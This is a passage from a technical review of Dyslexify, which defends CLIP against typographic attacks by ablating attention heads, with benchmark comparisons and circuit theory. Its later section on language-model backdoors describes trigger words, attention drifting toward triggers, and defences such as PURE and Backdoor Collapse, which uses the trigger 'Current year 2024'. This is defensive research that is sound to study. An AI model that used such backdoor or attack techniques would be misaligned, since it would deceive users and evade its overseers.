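| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 82,944 weight rows | 5% | 200,000 |

For each random group, Shah and colleagues set the weights of its components to zero and recorded the model's margin on every test image. Here the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They then fitted a separate linear model for each image:

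predicted margin = b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the components i that remain active

The weight wᵢ estimates how much component i contributes to the correct answer. A negative weight means that ablating the component should help.

They tested the fit on random groups that they had not used to estimate the weights. For ResNet-50 with 5% of the filters ablated, the correlation between predicted and actual margins averaged 0.65. Estimating each weight by ablating that filter alone gave a correlation of only 0.34, the best of the four alternatives they tried.

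A sum of fitted weights therefore predicts joint ablations much better than a sum of single-component effects. The fitted weights account for roughly 42% of the variation in the margin, and single-component effects for roughly 12%, based on the squared correlations. Interactions may not explain all of the remaining 58%, because estimating 22,720 weights from 100,000 ablations also leaves some error.

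The redundant heads from the earlier example show why fitted weights can do better. Ablating P alone has no effect, so its single-head effect is zero. In a random ablation, however, Q is sometimes missing too, and then removing P raises attacked accuracy by 20 points. If each head is missing with probability π, independently of the others, a linear fit gives each head an effect of

20 × π points

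This is ten points if half the heads are missing and one point if 5% are. The fit shows that both heads matter but understates their joint effect, especially when few heads are ablated.

Predictions also get worse when the ablations are larger than those used for the fit. On ResNet-18, the correlation fell gently, from 0.74 with 10% of the filters ablated to 0.70 with 12.5% and 0.68 with 15%. Shah and colleagues suggest that models that allow for interactions might do better.

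The figure of 0.65 may not apply to heads. Removing 5% of ResNet-50's filters takes out more than 1,100 small parts scattered across the network, whereas Dyslexify removes eight large parts from ViT-B. But the method works for any kind of component, and it should take less computation for heads because there are so few of them. In 5,000 random ablations of 14 of ViT-B's 144 heads, each pair would be ablated together about 44 times.

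### Editing models with fitted weights

Shah and colleagues also used the weights to choose components to ablate. Their procedure, COAR-Edit, needs a few target images, where the model should change, and a few reference images, where it should not. For each component, it compares the average weight on the two sets:

τ = (mean weight on target images − mean weight on reference images) / standard error of the difference

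The procedure ablates the k components with the most negative values of τ to improve performance on the target images. The user chooses k, for example by testing several values on separate images. Because the procedure selects all k components at once, it relies on additivity much more than Dyslexify does.

| Problem | Network | Components ablated | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
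| Synthetic typographic attacks | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 300 | 51% | 89% |
| Real typographic attacks | CLIP ViT-B/16 | the same 300 | 54% | 86% |
| Backdoor trigger | ResNet-18 | 25 | 37% | 84% |
| Least accurate group, Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 210 | 64% | 83% |
| Least accurate group, CelebA | ResNet-50 | 26 | 47% | 85% |

For CLIP, Shah and colleagues used 180 images of household objects, 95% of which the unmodified model classified correctly when there was no attack. They chose the components using only 15 pairs of images with and without a synthetic attack. The improvement carried over to real attacks, and accuracy on unattacked images did not fall. The 300 chosen components made up 0.4% of the total, which suggests that a defence can work with much smaller units than whole heads.

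In the backdoor experiment, half of the aeroplane images in the training data had a blue square added, so the network learned to associate the square with aeroplanes. Adding the square to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. Ten pairs of images were enough to find 25 filters whose removal raised accuracy on these images to 84%, while changing accuracy on images without the square by no more than one percentage point.

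These edits show that a sum of fitted weights can be good enough for choosing components even when it predicts their joint effect imperfectly. However, COAR-Edit has no accuracy budget, and overall test accuracy fell by 5% on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. Dyslexify's search could enforce a budget if it ranked the components by their fitted weights and tested them in that order.

### Self-repair and backup heads

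Some networks partly compensate for an ablation, which is called self-repair. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 Small, a language model that Wang and colleagues studied in 2022. In their task, the model must complete a sentence about Mary giving something to John with his name rather than hers. Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When these heads are ablated, backup heads that normally contribute little begin to copy it instead.

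*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) reports a different mechanism in the same model. Two heads normally reduce the score of a name that earlier heads have predicted. Once the name movers stop predicting "John", these heads have less to suppress, so its score falls less than expected. This mechanism accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the task.

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component adds to the score of the correct word without going through later components. The total effect also includes the changes that ablating the component causes in later components. Ablating an important component often does less damage than its direct effect suggests, even though one would expect at least as much, since later components may depend on it.

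In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a language model with seven billion parameters, ablating one layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. The response was strongest when they ablated middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer contributing more, and some from MLP blocks that stopped pushing the score down.

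Wang and colleagues suggested that such backups might result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, which ruled it out as a general explanation. They also warned that ranking components by the damage from ablating them gives a distorted picture of the intact network.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads and ordinary text. They define

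self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the score by only 0.2, the difference of 0.3 is self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

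Incomplete self-repair is a fairly small problem for Dyslexify, since any positive gain is enough. Rushing and Nanda similarly note that, when finding circuits, a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after losing much of their measured effect. Dyslexify is more likely to miss borderline heads and heads whose loss the network fully repairs.

Self-repair can make the search miss a useful combination of heads only when it comes from backup heads. Suppose instead that a head adds 1 to the score of the written word and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both, so the word's score falls by only 0.3. This is the head's true net effect, and ablating more heads will not lower the score by the other 0.7. If a backup head had caused the self-repair, ablating it as well would reduce the word's influence further.

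Part of the self-repair in language models comes from LayerNorm, an operation that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its scores. If S is the original scale and S′ the scale after ablation, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, so S/S′ is above 1 and the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this growth restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. In one head they examined closely, zero ablation reduced the scale on every word they analysed, mean ablation on 98.75% and resampling on 90.66%. They therefore advise against zero ablation, which Dyslexify uses.

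This mechanism should matter less for CLIP's accuracy, because the final rescaling multiplies all label scores by nearly the same factor and so rarely changes which label comes first. CLIP's cosine similarity also does not depend on the length of the image's vector. Rescaling in earlier layers could still change what later heads do.

More recent work shows that components can oppose one another even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of language models. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, whereas those of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. Changing the strength of one layer's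 contribution caused the next layer to adjust its correction.

Vision transformers may behave differently. Patrawala and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found positive similarity between layers in these models, meaning that the layers tend to reinforce each other. Layers would then directly correct each other less often. But the finding is also consistent with several layers writing the same information, so removing one might change little. These studies measured whole layers, so they do not show how often two heads in CLIP compensate for each other's removal.

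Dyslexify selects eight heads in ViT-B. These have only 256 subsets, so a user could ablate each subset and compare the joint effect with the sum of the single-head effects. This would show how far the selected heads depart from additivity, but it would not reveal redundant heads that the search skipped. Finding those would require testing combinations of heads from further down the ranking.

### When greedy search has a guarantee

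Greedy search comes with a mathematical guarantee if the gains have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. This means that adding a head to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

G(S ∪ {h}) − G(S) ≥ G(S′ ∪ {h}) − G(S′), where S is part of S′ and h is not in S′

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that full greedy search then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain from k elements. Their result also requires monotonicity, which means that adding an element never lowers the gain.

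The proof is short. Let G* be the best gain from any k heads, and let S be the set chosen so far. Adding all k of the best heads to S would close the gap G* − G(S), so with diminishing returns at least one of them must close 1/k of it alone. Full greedy search picks a head that is at least as good. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap, and after k steps the remainder is at most

(1 − 1/k)ᵏ < 1/e ≈ 37%

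For eight heads, the remainder is at most 34%, so the search would achieve at least 66% of the best gain.

Dyslexify does not meet these conditions, because it considers heads in a fixed order and its budget limits lost accuracy rather than the number of heads. Submodularity alone cannot protect a fixed-order search from a bad ranking. In the example where a bad ranking reduced the gain from 20 points to 0.1, the effects were perfectly additive, and additive effects are submodular.

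Redundancy also breaks the guarantee for full greedy search. Adding redundant components usually brings diminishing returns, but ablation removes components, and each removal can matter more than the last. If a room has two smoke alarms, removing one makes little difference, but removing the other leaves the room unprotected. Similarly, if either of two heads can carry the written word, ablating the first gains nothing and ablating the second gains a lot.

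A weaker version of the guarantee allows for some growth in the gains. It uses the submodularity ratio γ, which Das and Kempe introduced in 2011 for choosing variables in regression. For a group of heads and a set already ablated, one divides the sum of the separate gains by the joint gain:

Σ [G(S ∪ {h}) − G(S)] / [G(S ∪ R) − G(S)], summed over the heads h in the group R

γ is the smallest value of this ratio over the sets the search could encounter and groups of up to k heads. Full greedy search on a monotone function then achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best gain. When γ is 1, this is the original guarantee.

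For the redundant heads, the separate gains add up to 0 and the joint gain is 20, so γ is 0 and the guarantee is worthless. If ablating either head alone gained 2 points, the ratio for this pair would be 4/20 = 0.2, and the guarantee would be at most 18%. The search might do much better, since the guarantee covers the worst case. In this example, it would gain 2 points by ablating one head and 18 more by ablating the other, reaching the best result.

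Accuracy is not monotone either. Clean accuracy in ViT-B rose when Dyslexify ablated a few heads, but it would fall to chance if all the heads were ablated. Attacked accuracy must also fall eventually, because a model that can't recognise objects can't name them under attack. Attacked accuracy might still be close to monotone over the small sets of heads that Dyslexify considers, but no theorem guarantees it.

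### How hard it is to find the best set

Finding a smallest set of components to ablate is computationally hard for neural networks in general. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved this for neurons in multilayer perceptrons in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. One of the problems they studied is to find, for a given network and a single input, a set of at most u neurons whose ablation changes the network's output.

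The decision version of this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed set of heads quickly, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case. The problem is at least as hard if the ablation must work for all possible inputs.

The problem remains hard, by a finer-grained measure, even if the network has few layers, inputs and outputs, its weights are small, and only a few neurons need to be ablated. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of efficient approximation, including algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest set.

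These results make it unlikely that a fast search like Dyslexify's could find the smallest set in every network, whatever ranking it used. But they are worst-case results, so they do not show that any particular CLIP model is hard to analyse. They also concern neurons, whereas ViT-B has only 144 heads.

One easier related question is whether a network's output survives the ablation of every group of up to k neurons from a chosen list. This directly tests redundancy. The test is hard in general but manageable when the list is short, because one can check every combination.

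Another tractable goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a set of components that reproduces the behaviour and includes at least one component without which the behaviour is lost. Binary search finds one in about eight tests for 144 heads. The behaviour is present when no components are ablated and usually absent when all are. With the components in a fixed order, ablating the first half shows which half must contain a change from present to absent, and repeating this narrows the change down to a single component.

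The same method could find a place in Dyslexify's ranking where ablating one more head exceeds the accuracy budget. It would be much faster than testing every head, but the resulting set could include many heads whose ablation does not improve robustness. Accuracy does not always fall as more heads are ablated, so it might also cross the budget limit again further down the ranking.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, study a greedy search that starts with the whole network and removes each component in turn if the remaining circuit still matches the original model. They show that if the behaviour is monotone, meaning that adding components to a matching circuit never breaks the match, then no group of components can be removed from the final circuit without breaking the match.

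Without that condition, a one-at-a-time search can get stuck. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is always x₂. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it correct. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván describe a related problem, in which removing components from an incomplete circuit can make it complete by the usual definition.

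A circuit that matches the model on the images tested may also fail on slightly different ones. To address this, Hadad and colleagues used a program that proves bounds on a network's output for every input in a small region. On four image-processing tasks, circuits chosen by ordinary testing stayed within the allowed error throughout the region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the task. Circuits chosen with this program always did, and they were only slightly larger, with about 19 filters instead of 16 on CIFAR-10.

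Finding a circuit for CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes with the prover and a quarter of a second without it. The networks were small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current provers cannot handle the largest modern models.

In their theory, under monotonicity, the smallest set of components a defender can ablate to block a behaviour is the smallest set containing at least one component from every circuit that can produce it. If P and Q can each carry the written word alone, there are two circuits and the defender must ablate both heads. If both heads are needed to carry the word, there is only one circuit and ablating either head is enough.

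One of their algorithms looks for blocking sets by testing components one at a time, then in pairs, then in groups of three. ViT-B has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. At the speed of Dyslexify's search on the full ImageNet-100 training set, testing all the pairs would take at least five days. Testing only pairs from the 40 highest-ranked heads would take at least nine hours, or much less with fewer images. This shorter test would find redundant pairs that Dyslexify's search skips, provided that both heads are among those 40.

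## How well the method works on typographic attacks and other weaknesses

Dyslexify ablates between 8 and 29 heads and recovers 60% to 73% of the accuracy that CLIP loses to printed words on ImageNet-100. It also helps on photographs of real handwritten notes, though the amount varies a lot between models. There is much less evidence that the method works on other weaknesses, because most studies that trace a weakness to attention heads do not then remove those heads within an accuracy budget.

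### The test images

Hufe and colleagues tested their ablated models on six sets of attacked images. They made three of these by printing misleading words in Times New Roman, Georgia or Arial on pictures from ImageNet-100, Food-101 and Aircraft. The attacked ImageNet-100 test set is the least demanding of the six because, although the search did not use its pictures, it chose which heads to ablate using training images with the same kind of attack.

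The other three collections come from earlier papers on defending CLIP and mostly show objects with misleading notes stuck to them. RTA-100 has 1,000 images in 100 categories. Hufe and colleagues describe them all as handmade attacks using Post-it notes, but Liu and colleagues describe a mixture of real and synthetic attacks. Disentangling has 180 photographs (Liu and colleagues count 171), and PAINT has 110.

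The sizes of these test sets limit how precisely they can measure accuracy. On PAINT, each image accounts for 0.9 percentage points, and a measured accuracy of 72% has a 95% margin of error of about eight points. The margin is about three points on RTA-100 and just over one point on the 5,000 test images of ImageNet-100.

### Results on five models

The five models come from OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of CLIP. The table gives accuracy after ablation, with the change from the unmodified model in brackets.

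| Model | Heads ablated | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, attacked | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 75.0% (+0.6) | 66.8% (+19.9) | 68.3% (+12.0) | 85.0% (+31.1) | 72.7% (+14.5) |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.5% (−0.2) | 72.2% (+20.3) | 71.0% (+16.6) | 60.6% (+10.0) | 76.4% (+14.5) |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.4% (−0.3) | 75.3% (+21.3) | 68.3% (+15.2) | 72.2% (+26.7) | 70.9% (+21.8) |
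| ViT-g | 29 of 480 | 82.6% (−0.7) | 68.8% (+22.1) | 62.0% (+12.0) | 67.2% (+9.4) | 71.8% (+16.4) |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 84.7% (−0.3) | 78.6% (+16.7) | 72.9% (+11.9) | 68.3% (+20.0) | 69.1% (+21.8) |

Ablation greatly improves accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 images, by similar amounts across models. The gains are even more similar as a share of the accuracy lost to the attack. Printed words lowered ViT-B's accuracy by 27.4 points, and ablation recovered 19.9 of them, or 73%. The share was also 72% or 73% in ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-bigG, but 60% in ViT-g. ViT-bigG gained the fewest points mainly because it had lost the fewest.

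Removing the same heads also helped on attacked pictures of food and aeroplanes, which were not used in the search. ViT-L recovered about 76% of its lost accuracy on Food-101 but only 42% on Aircraft. Hufe and colleagues do not explain the difference. Many aircraft names consist largely of digits, such as "747-300", so the heads that detect them may differ slightly from those that detect ordinary words.

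Accuracy rose in all fifteen combinations of a model and a collection of real photographs. The average gain was 13.5 points on RTA-100, 19.4 on Disentangling and 17.8 on PAINT. These gains are the best evidence that the search found heads that respond to writing in general, not just to three computer fonts.

A user can't predict the benefit for one model from the benefit for another. On Disentangling, ablation corrected a net 56 of 180 answers in ViT-B but only 18 in ViT-L, a difference too large to be due to chance. The ablated models are still not safe, as they give a wrong answer for 27% to 38% of the images in RTA-100.

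By Hufe and colleagues' count, the selected heads make up between 4.5% and 10.1% of each model's total. Their total for ViT-L is too low, and those for the three larger models seem to be too, since every total in the table works out to twelve heads per layer and Liu and colleagues describe layers of sixteen. With sixteen heads per layer, the selected heads would make up between 3.4% and 7.6% of the total in each of these four models. If the search also covered only twelve heads per layer, it skipped a quarter of the heads in these models and may have missed some useful ones.

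### Comparison with Defense-Prefix

Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui introduced in 2023, places a learned token before the name of each label, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [token] dog". Training adjusts only this token, until the label vectors match attacked images of the right object. The image encoder doesn't change, so the image's vector still encodes the printed word. Defense-Prefix can therefore help only when a system compares images with text. Dyslexify changes the image's vector, so it could also help a system that searches for similar pictures.

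Hufe and colleagues trained Defense-Prefix for ViT-L with six passes over the attacked ImageNet-100 training images, then compared it with attention-head ablation on real photographs.

| Collection | Unmodified ViT-L | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| Disentangling | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| PAINT | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |

Dyslexify beats Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 and PAINT but loses on the third collection. Its lead on PAINT is only five images, while the other two differences are too large to be chance. The better defence overall depends on how the results are combined. Defense-Prefix is ahead when the three percentages are averaged, 72.3% to 69.3%, but Dyslexify is ahead when all 1,290 images are pooled, 70.0% to 65.9%, because most of them belong to RTA-100.

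The results on clean images are mixed too. Defense-Prefix gained accuracy on ImageNet-100 and lost more than Dyslexify on Aircraft. On Food-101 it lost 0.65 points, slightly more than half as much as Dyslexify. For this model, ablating heads is about as good as training a defence on the same labelled data, but not clearly better.

### Blurring the text instead

Detecting and blurring text, which barely changed clean accuracy, is also a strong defence. Hufe and colleagues tested it at a reviewer's suggestion, using an existing text detector called PaddleOCR, and report the results for ImageNet-100 only. On attacked images, the accuracies were:

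| Defence | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | ViT-g | ViT-bigG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 46.7% | 61.9% |
| Dyslexify | 66.8% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Blur | 68.5% | 75.1% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| Both | 67.9% | 74.3% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 80.5% |

Blurring beats Dyslexify on every model, by 1.7 to 4.6 points on four of them and by 10.8 points on ViT-g. Using both defences is no better than blurring alone, which suggests that the heads that Dyslexify ablates add little to the error once the writing is illegible.

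Hufe and colleagues accept that the baseline is strong, but they point out that its detector uses computation every time it runs. They also argue that blurring doesn't explain how CLIP goes wrong, whereas Dyslexify shows that understanding a model's internal workings can lead directly to a repair.

The argument about cost is sound for anyone who processes images in bulk. The argument about insight justifies the research, but it doesn't give someone who only needs a robust classifier a reason to deploy Dyslexify. Blurring also removes the word from the patches as well as from the cls token, so it should protect systems that pass the patch vectors to a language model. The comparison does not measure this further advantage.

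On the other hand, text in a standard font is about the easiest for a detector to find. Handwriting on a crumpled note is harder, and any word the detector misses still has its full effect on CLIP. A test on RTA-100 would show whether the lead holds on real photographs.

### A model for diagnosing skin lesions

Hufe and colleagues also applied Dyslexify to WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L adapted to classify photographs of skin lesions. A false diagnosis written on the picture could mislead such a model. They ranked the heads as before but ran the search on ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images that they sorted into benign and malignant. They then tested the resulting model on four collections.

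| Collection | Clean, original | Clean, ablated | Attacked, original | Attacked, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 84.4% | 62.1% | 81.4% |
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 32.5% | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 40.2% | 19.5% | 24.4% |

On the Melanoma images, ablation recovers 19.3 of the 22.0 points of accuracy lost to the attack, or about 88%. It recovers about 70% of the loss on ISIC2019, 55% on BCN20k and 31% on HAM10k. On the last two, the model has to choose among eight and seven diagnoses respectively, and its accuracy is poor even without an attack.

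The ISIC2019 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hufe and colleagues chose the heads on the same collection and do not describe a separate test set. ISIC2019 also includes images from BCN20k and HAM10k, so those two datasets are not fully independent tests either. Accuracy is also a crude measure here, because it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal mistakes.

The rise of 4.5 points on clean HAM10k images is unexplained. Skin photographs often include ruler marks or ink, so the ablated heads may have been responding to these. The experiment shows that the procedure can work on a specialised model if the user repeats the search on suitable images.

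### A comparison by the developers of a rival method

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues compared several defences on the same five model sizes, including two of their own, which choose heads by the Text Attribution Score and the Clarity Score. For Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix, they ran the original researchers' released code. They used the three collections of real photographs and ImageNet-100-Text-D, which they made by having an image-editing model add a misleading word to each of 5,000 pictures. The word appeared as a neon sign, a billboard, a watermark or one of four other kinds of text.

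The table shows average accuracy under attack over the five models.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Dyslexify, as first published | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | not tested |
| Heads chosen by Clarity Score | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
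| Heads chosen by Text Attribution Score | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

The Text Attribution Score beats the rerun of Dyslexify by 4.7 points on RTA-100, 12.1 on Disentangling and 0.7 on PAINT. Against Dyslexify's published figures, which come from a search with more data, its lead shrinks to 2.3 points on RTA-100 and 5.1 on Disentangling, and Dyslexify is slightly ahead on PAINT. The differences on PAINT are far too small to distinguish from noise. Liu and colleagues estimated the gain from the Text Attribution Score for ViT-L on PAINT at 4.5 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.5 to a gain of 13.6.

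The comparison is flawed because the defences were not all tested on exactly the same images, which Liu and colleagues do not mention. The set sizes can be worked out from the rounded percentages for individual models. On Disentangling, the figures for Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix are fractions of 180 images, but those for the two newer methods fit only a set of 160. On PAINT, the corresponding sets have 103 and 110 images.

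The difference in image sets probably does not explain the newer methods' lead. In Liu and colleagues' July paper, the unmodified models averaged 51.3% on the 180-image version of Disentangling, compared with 45.6% on the 160-image version in November. The newer methods seem to have been tested on the harder set, so comparing the methods on the same images might widen their lead on Disentangling.

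Another reason for caution is that researchers who compare their own method with someone else's usually know how to get better results from their own. Liu and colleagues also used a small set of synthetic attacks to choose the threshold for the Text Attribution Score, although the Clarity Score needed no such tuning.

Even so, both newer methods do better on the two largest collections, and neither needs a labelled search. Every defence lowered clean accuracy by about one point or less on average. In the rerun, Dyslexify also raised accuracy from 57.7% to 71.4% on styles of text that its search had never used, such as neon signs and billboards.

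### Attackers who adapt to the defence

All of these results come from attacks designed without the defence in mind. Security researchers usually also test a defence against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and tries to get round it. Many defences that looked strong at first have failed such tests.

Hufe and colleagues did not test the method against an adaptive attack, one designed to get around this particular defense. They argue that such an attack isn't feasible because a written word, unlike the pixels of an image, can't be adjusted in small steps in the direction that most increases the model's error. That rules out one common way of building an adaptive attack, but an attacker can also learn by trial and error. Goh and colleagues' 2021 search for effective words needed no such adjustments.

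Liu and colleagues call their method a static defence against a static family of attacks. They expect it to work on new words and fonts, because the selected heads respond to how writing looks. They make no claim about text that looks very different from the text in their test images, or about attacks that work through heads they left active.

The same caution should apply to Dyslexify. Its gains show that ablation makes accidental confusion and simple attacks much less common, but no published figure for Dyslexify measures security against a determined attacker.

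### Mistakes in acronyms

Head ablation is unusually well suited to typographic attacks. The defender knows where the misleading text is, so ranking the heads is easy, and most heads that respond to text seem to matter little for recognising objects. Other weaknesses may lack one or both of these features.

*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024), an early example, studies how GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads, completes three-letter acronyms. For instance, the model should continue "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" with "O".

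They first looked for the attention heads that the model needs for this task. They replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with that head's output on a prompt that had a different third word, and measured how far the score of the correct letter fell relative to the highest-scoring wrong letter. Three heads stood out, in layers 8, 9 and 10.

They then generated 1,000 prompts that the model gets wrong by letting an algorithm change the third word. Words beginning with A and S were heavily overrepresented among these failures. To find the source, they calculated how much each head contributes directly to the score of a letter k:

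contribution = u_k · h

Here h is the head's output and u_k is the residual-stream direction that raises the score of letter k. On the failures, the head in layer 10 lowered the correct letter's lead the most, and it consistently favoured the letter Q.

García-Carrasco and colleagues scored all the heads and intervened on them one at a time. They did not ablate any group of heads, set a limit on clean accuracy or try to repair the model, which they left to future work. Their result suggests that a repair might be difficult, because the head that contributes most to the vulnerability is also one of the three that the model relies on to complete acronyms correctly. If a search like Dyslexify's ablated that head, the model might stop answering Q but lose the ability to answer correctly. The search would then either skip the head or run out of its accuracy budget.

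### Backdoors in language models

Backdoors are a closer parallel to typographic attacks, because a specific piece of the input causes the wrong answer. The parallel extends to the attention weights, where *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, a dissertation by Lyu (2025), describes an effect called attention focus drifting. A head in BERT may attend mainly to a meaningful word such as "brilliant" in an ordinary film review, but in a backdoored model the same head shifts its attention to the trigger, even if the trigger is an unremarkable word such as "entirely".

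Lyu pruned the drifting heads in different layers and found that accuracy improved on inputs with the trigger, so these heads seem to help the backdoor work. Lyu chose the heads by their attention, much as Dyslexify does, but pruned them to measure their influence, not to repair a model within an accuracy limit. The work led to a detector that uses attention to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

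PURE, a 2024 pruning defence that removes suspicious heads subject to an accuracy threshold, builds on the same observation. Of the backdoor methods discussed here, it is the closest to Dyslexify. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* identifies PURE's main limitation. A one-word trigger draws attention to a single position, which is easy to spot, but a whole-sentence trigger spreads attention over many words, so no single word stands out. Dyslexify avoids this problem by adding up the attention on all the patches that contain text. This works only because the defender put the text there, whereas someone inspecting a suspect language model does not usually know what the trigger is.

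*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads* therefore uses a different signal, which is that a trigger makes many heads attend to the input in nearly the same way. For three kinds of backdoor in Llama 2, the most similar 1% of head pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.89 to 0.93 on clean inputs and 0.97 to 0.995 on triggered ones. Each head gets a safety score:

safety = 1 − [α × similarity + (1 − α) × importance]

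Similarity is the head's highest cosine similarity to any other head. Importance measures how strongly the model's loss depends on the head's output, relative to the most important head. α sets the balance between similarity and importance. Heads with low scores count as suspicious.

The method retrains the suspicious heads together until their attention resembles the average of the safe heads, rather than ablating them. It then briefly trains the model on clean examples, changing these heads more slowly than the rest. It checks performance after each round but does not use a fixed limit on lost accuracy to decide when to stop.

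Retraining makes sense with this score because the score rates important heads as more suspicious. The most suspicious heads are therefore often ones that the model needs for its ordinary task, and removing them could exhaust a one-point accuracy budget almost immediately.

*Backdoor Collapse* by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) also reports large effects from removing single heads. Lin and colleagues used ablation to investigate why their defence works, but the defence itself does not ablate heads. It adds two known backdoors to a suspect model, which draws the unknown backdoor's internal representation towards the new ones, and then trains the model to respond normally to all of them. This reduced the average success rate of the unknown backdoors to 4.41%.

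In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers ablated one head at a time in the layers that mattered most for the backdoor triggered by "Current year 2024". They made the head spread its attention evenly over the current word and all earlier ones, so it could still pass on information but no longer select it. Ablating a single head lowered the attack's success rate by 40.2% on average before they added the new backdoors, and by 93.6% afterwards.

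These figures are hard to interpret, though they look very good for a defender. Before the new backdoors, the effect ranged only from 39.8% to 43.2%, so every tested head in those layers mattered about equally, and a ranking would barely distinguish them. The effects also can't be additive, because three heads would together account for more than the whole attack.

One possible explanation is that the backdoor needs all of these heads at once, so that disabling any of them breaks it. In that case, a search like Dyslexify's might need to remove only one or two heads. Another is that flattening the attention of any head in such a layer disrupts the model in general, and the search would then probably exceed its accuracy budget at the first head it tried. Measuring clean accuracy after each ablation would help distinguish these explanations, but Lin and colleagues set no limit on how much clean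 accuracy the ablated models could lose.

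## Whether the selected heads are a minimal circuit

Hufe and colleagues call the heads that Dyslexify ablates a typographic circuit. They define a circuit as any subset of heads, so the term implies little by itself, and they describe their circuits as sparse, not minimal. But a reader could easily take "typographic circuit" to mean that exactly these heads carry the written word to the cls token. That interpretation combines four claims, and Dyslexify's search tests only the first.

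| Claim | How to test it | Tested by the search? |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating the set weakens the behaviour | Ablate the set and measure attacked accuracy | Yes |
| The set alone can produce the behaviour (faithfulness) | Ablate everything outside the set | No |
| The set leaves out nothing relevant (completeness) | Ablate parts of the set, with and without the rest of the model | No |
| Every member of the set is needed (minimality) | Take members out of the set one at a time | No |

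### Three definitions

Wang and colleagues, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), defined the last three terms while studying how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about Mary and John. Let M be the whole model, and let F(C) be its average performance when everything outside the circuit C is ablated. They measured performance by how far the score of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one. With ∖ meaning "without", the definitions are:

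- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- **Minimality:** for every member v of C, there is a subset K of the other members for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

In the earlier example, either of the redundant heads P and Q can carry the written word alone. A circuit containing only P is therefore faithful, but it is not complete, because ablating P leaves the circuit with no head to carry the word while the whole model still has Q. The circuit containing both heads is complete, and it is also minimal by this definition, because each head matters once the other is ablated. A minimal circuit can therefore include backups, as long as each one matters in some situation.

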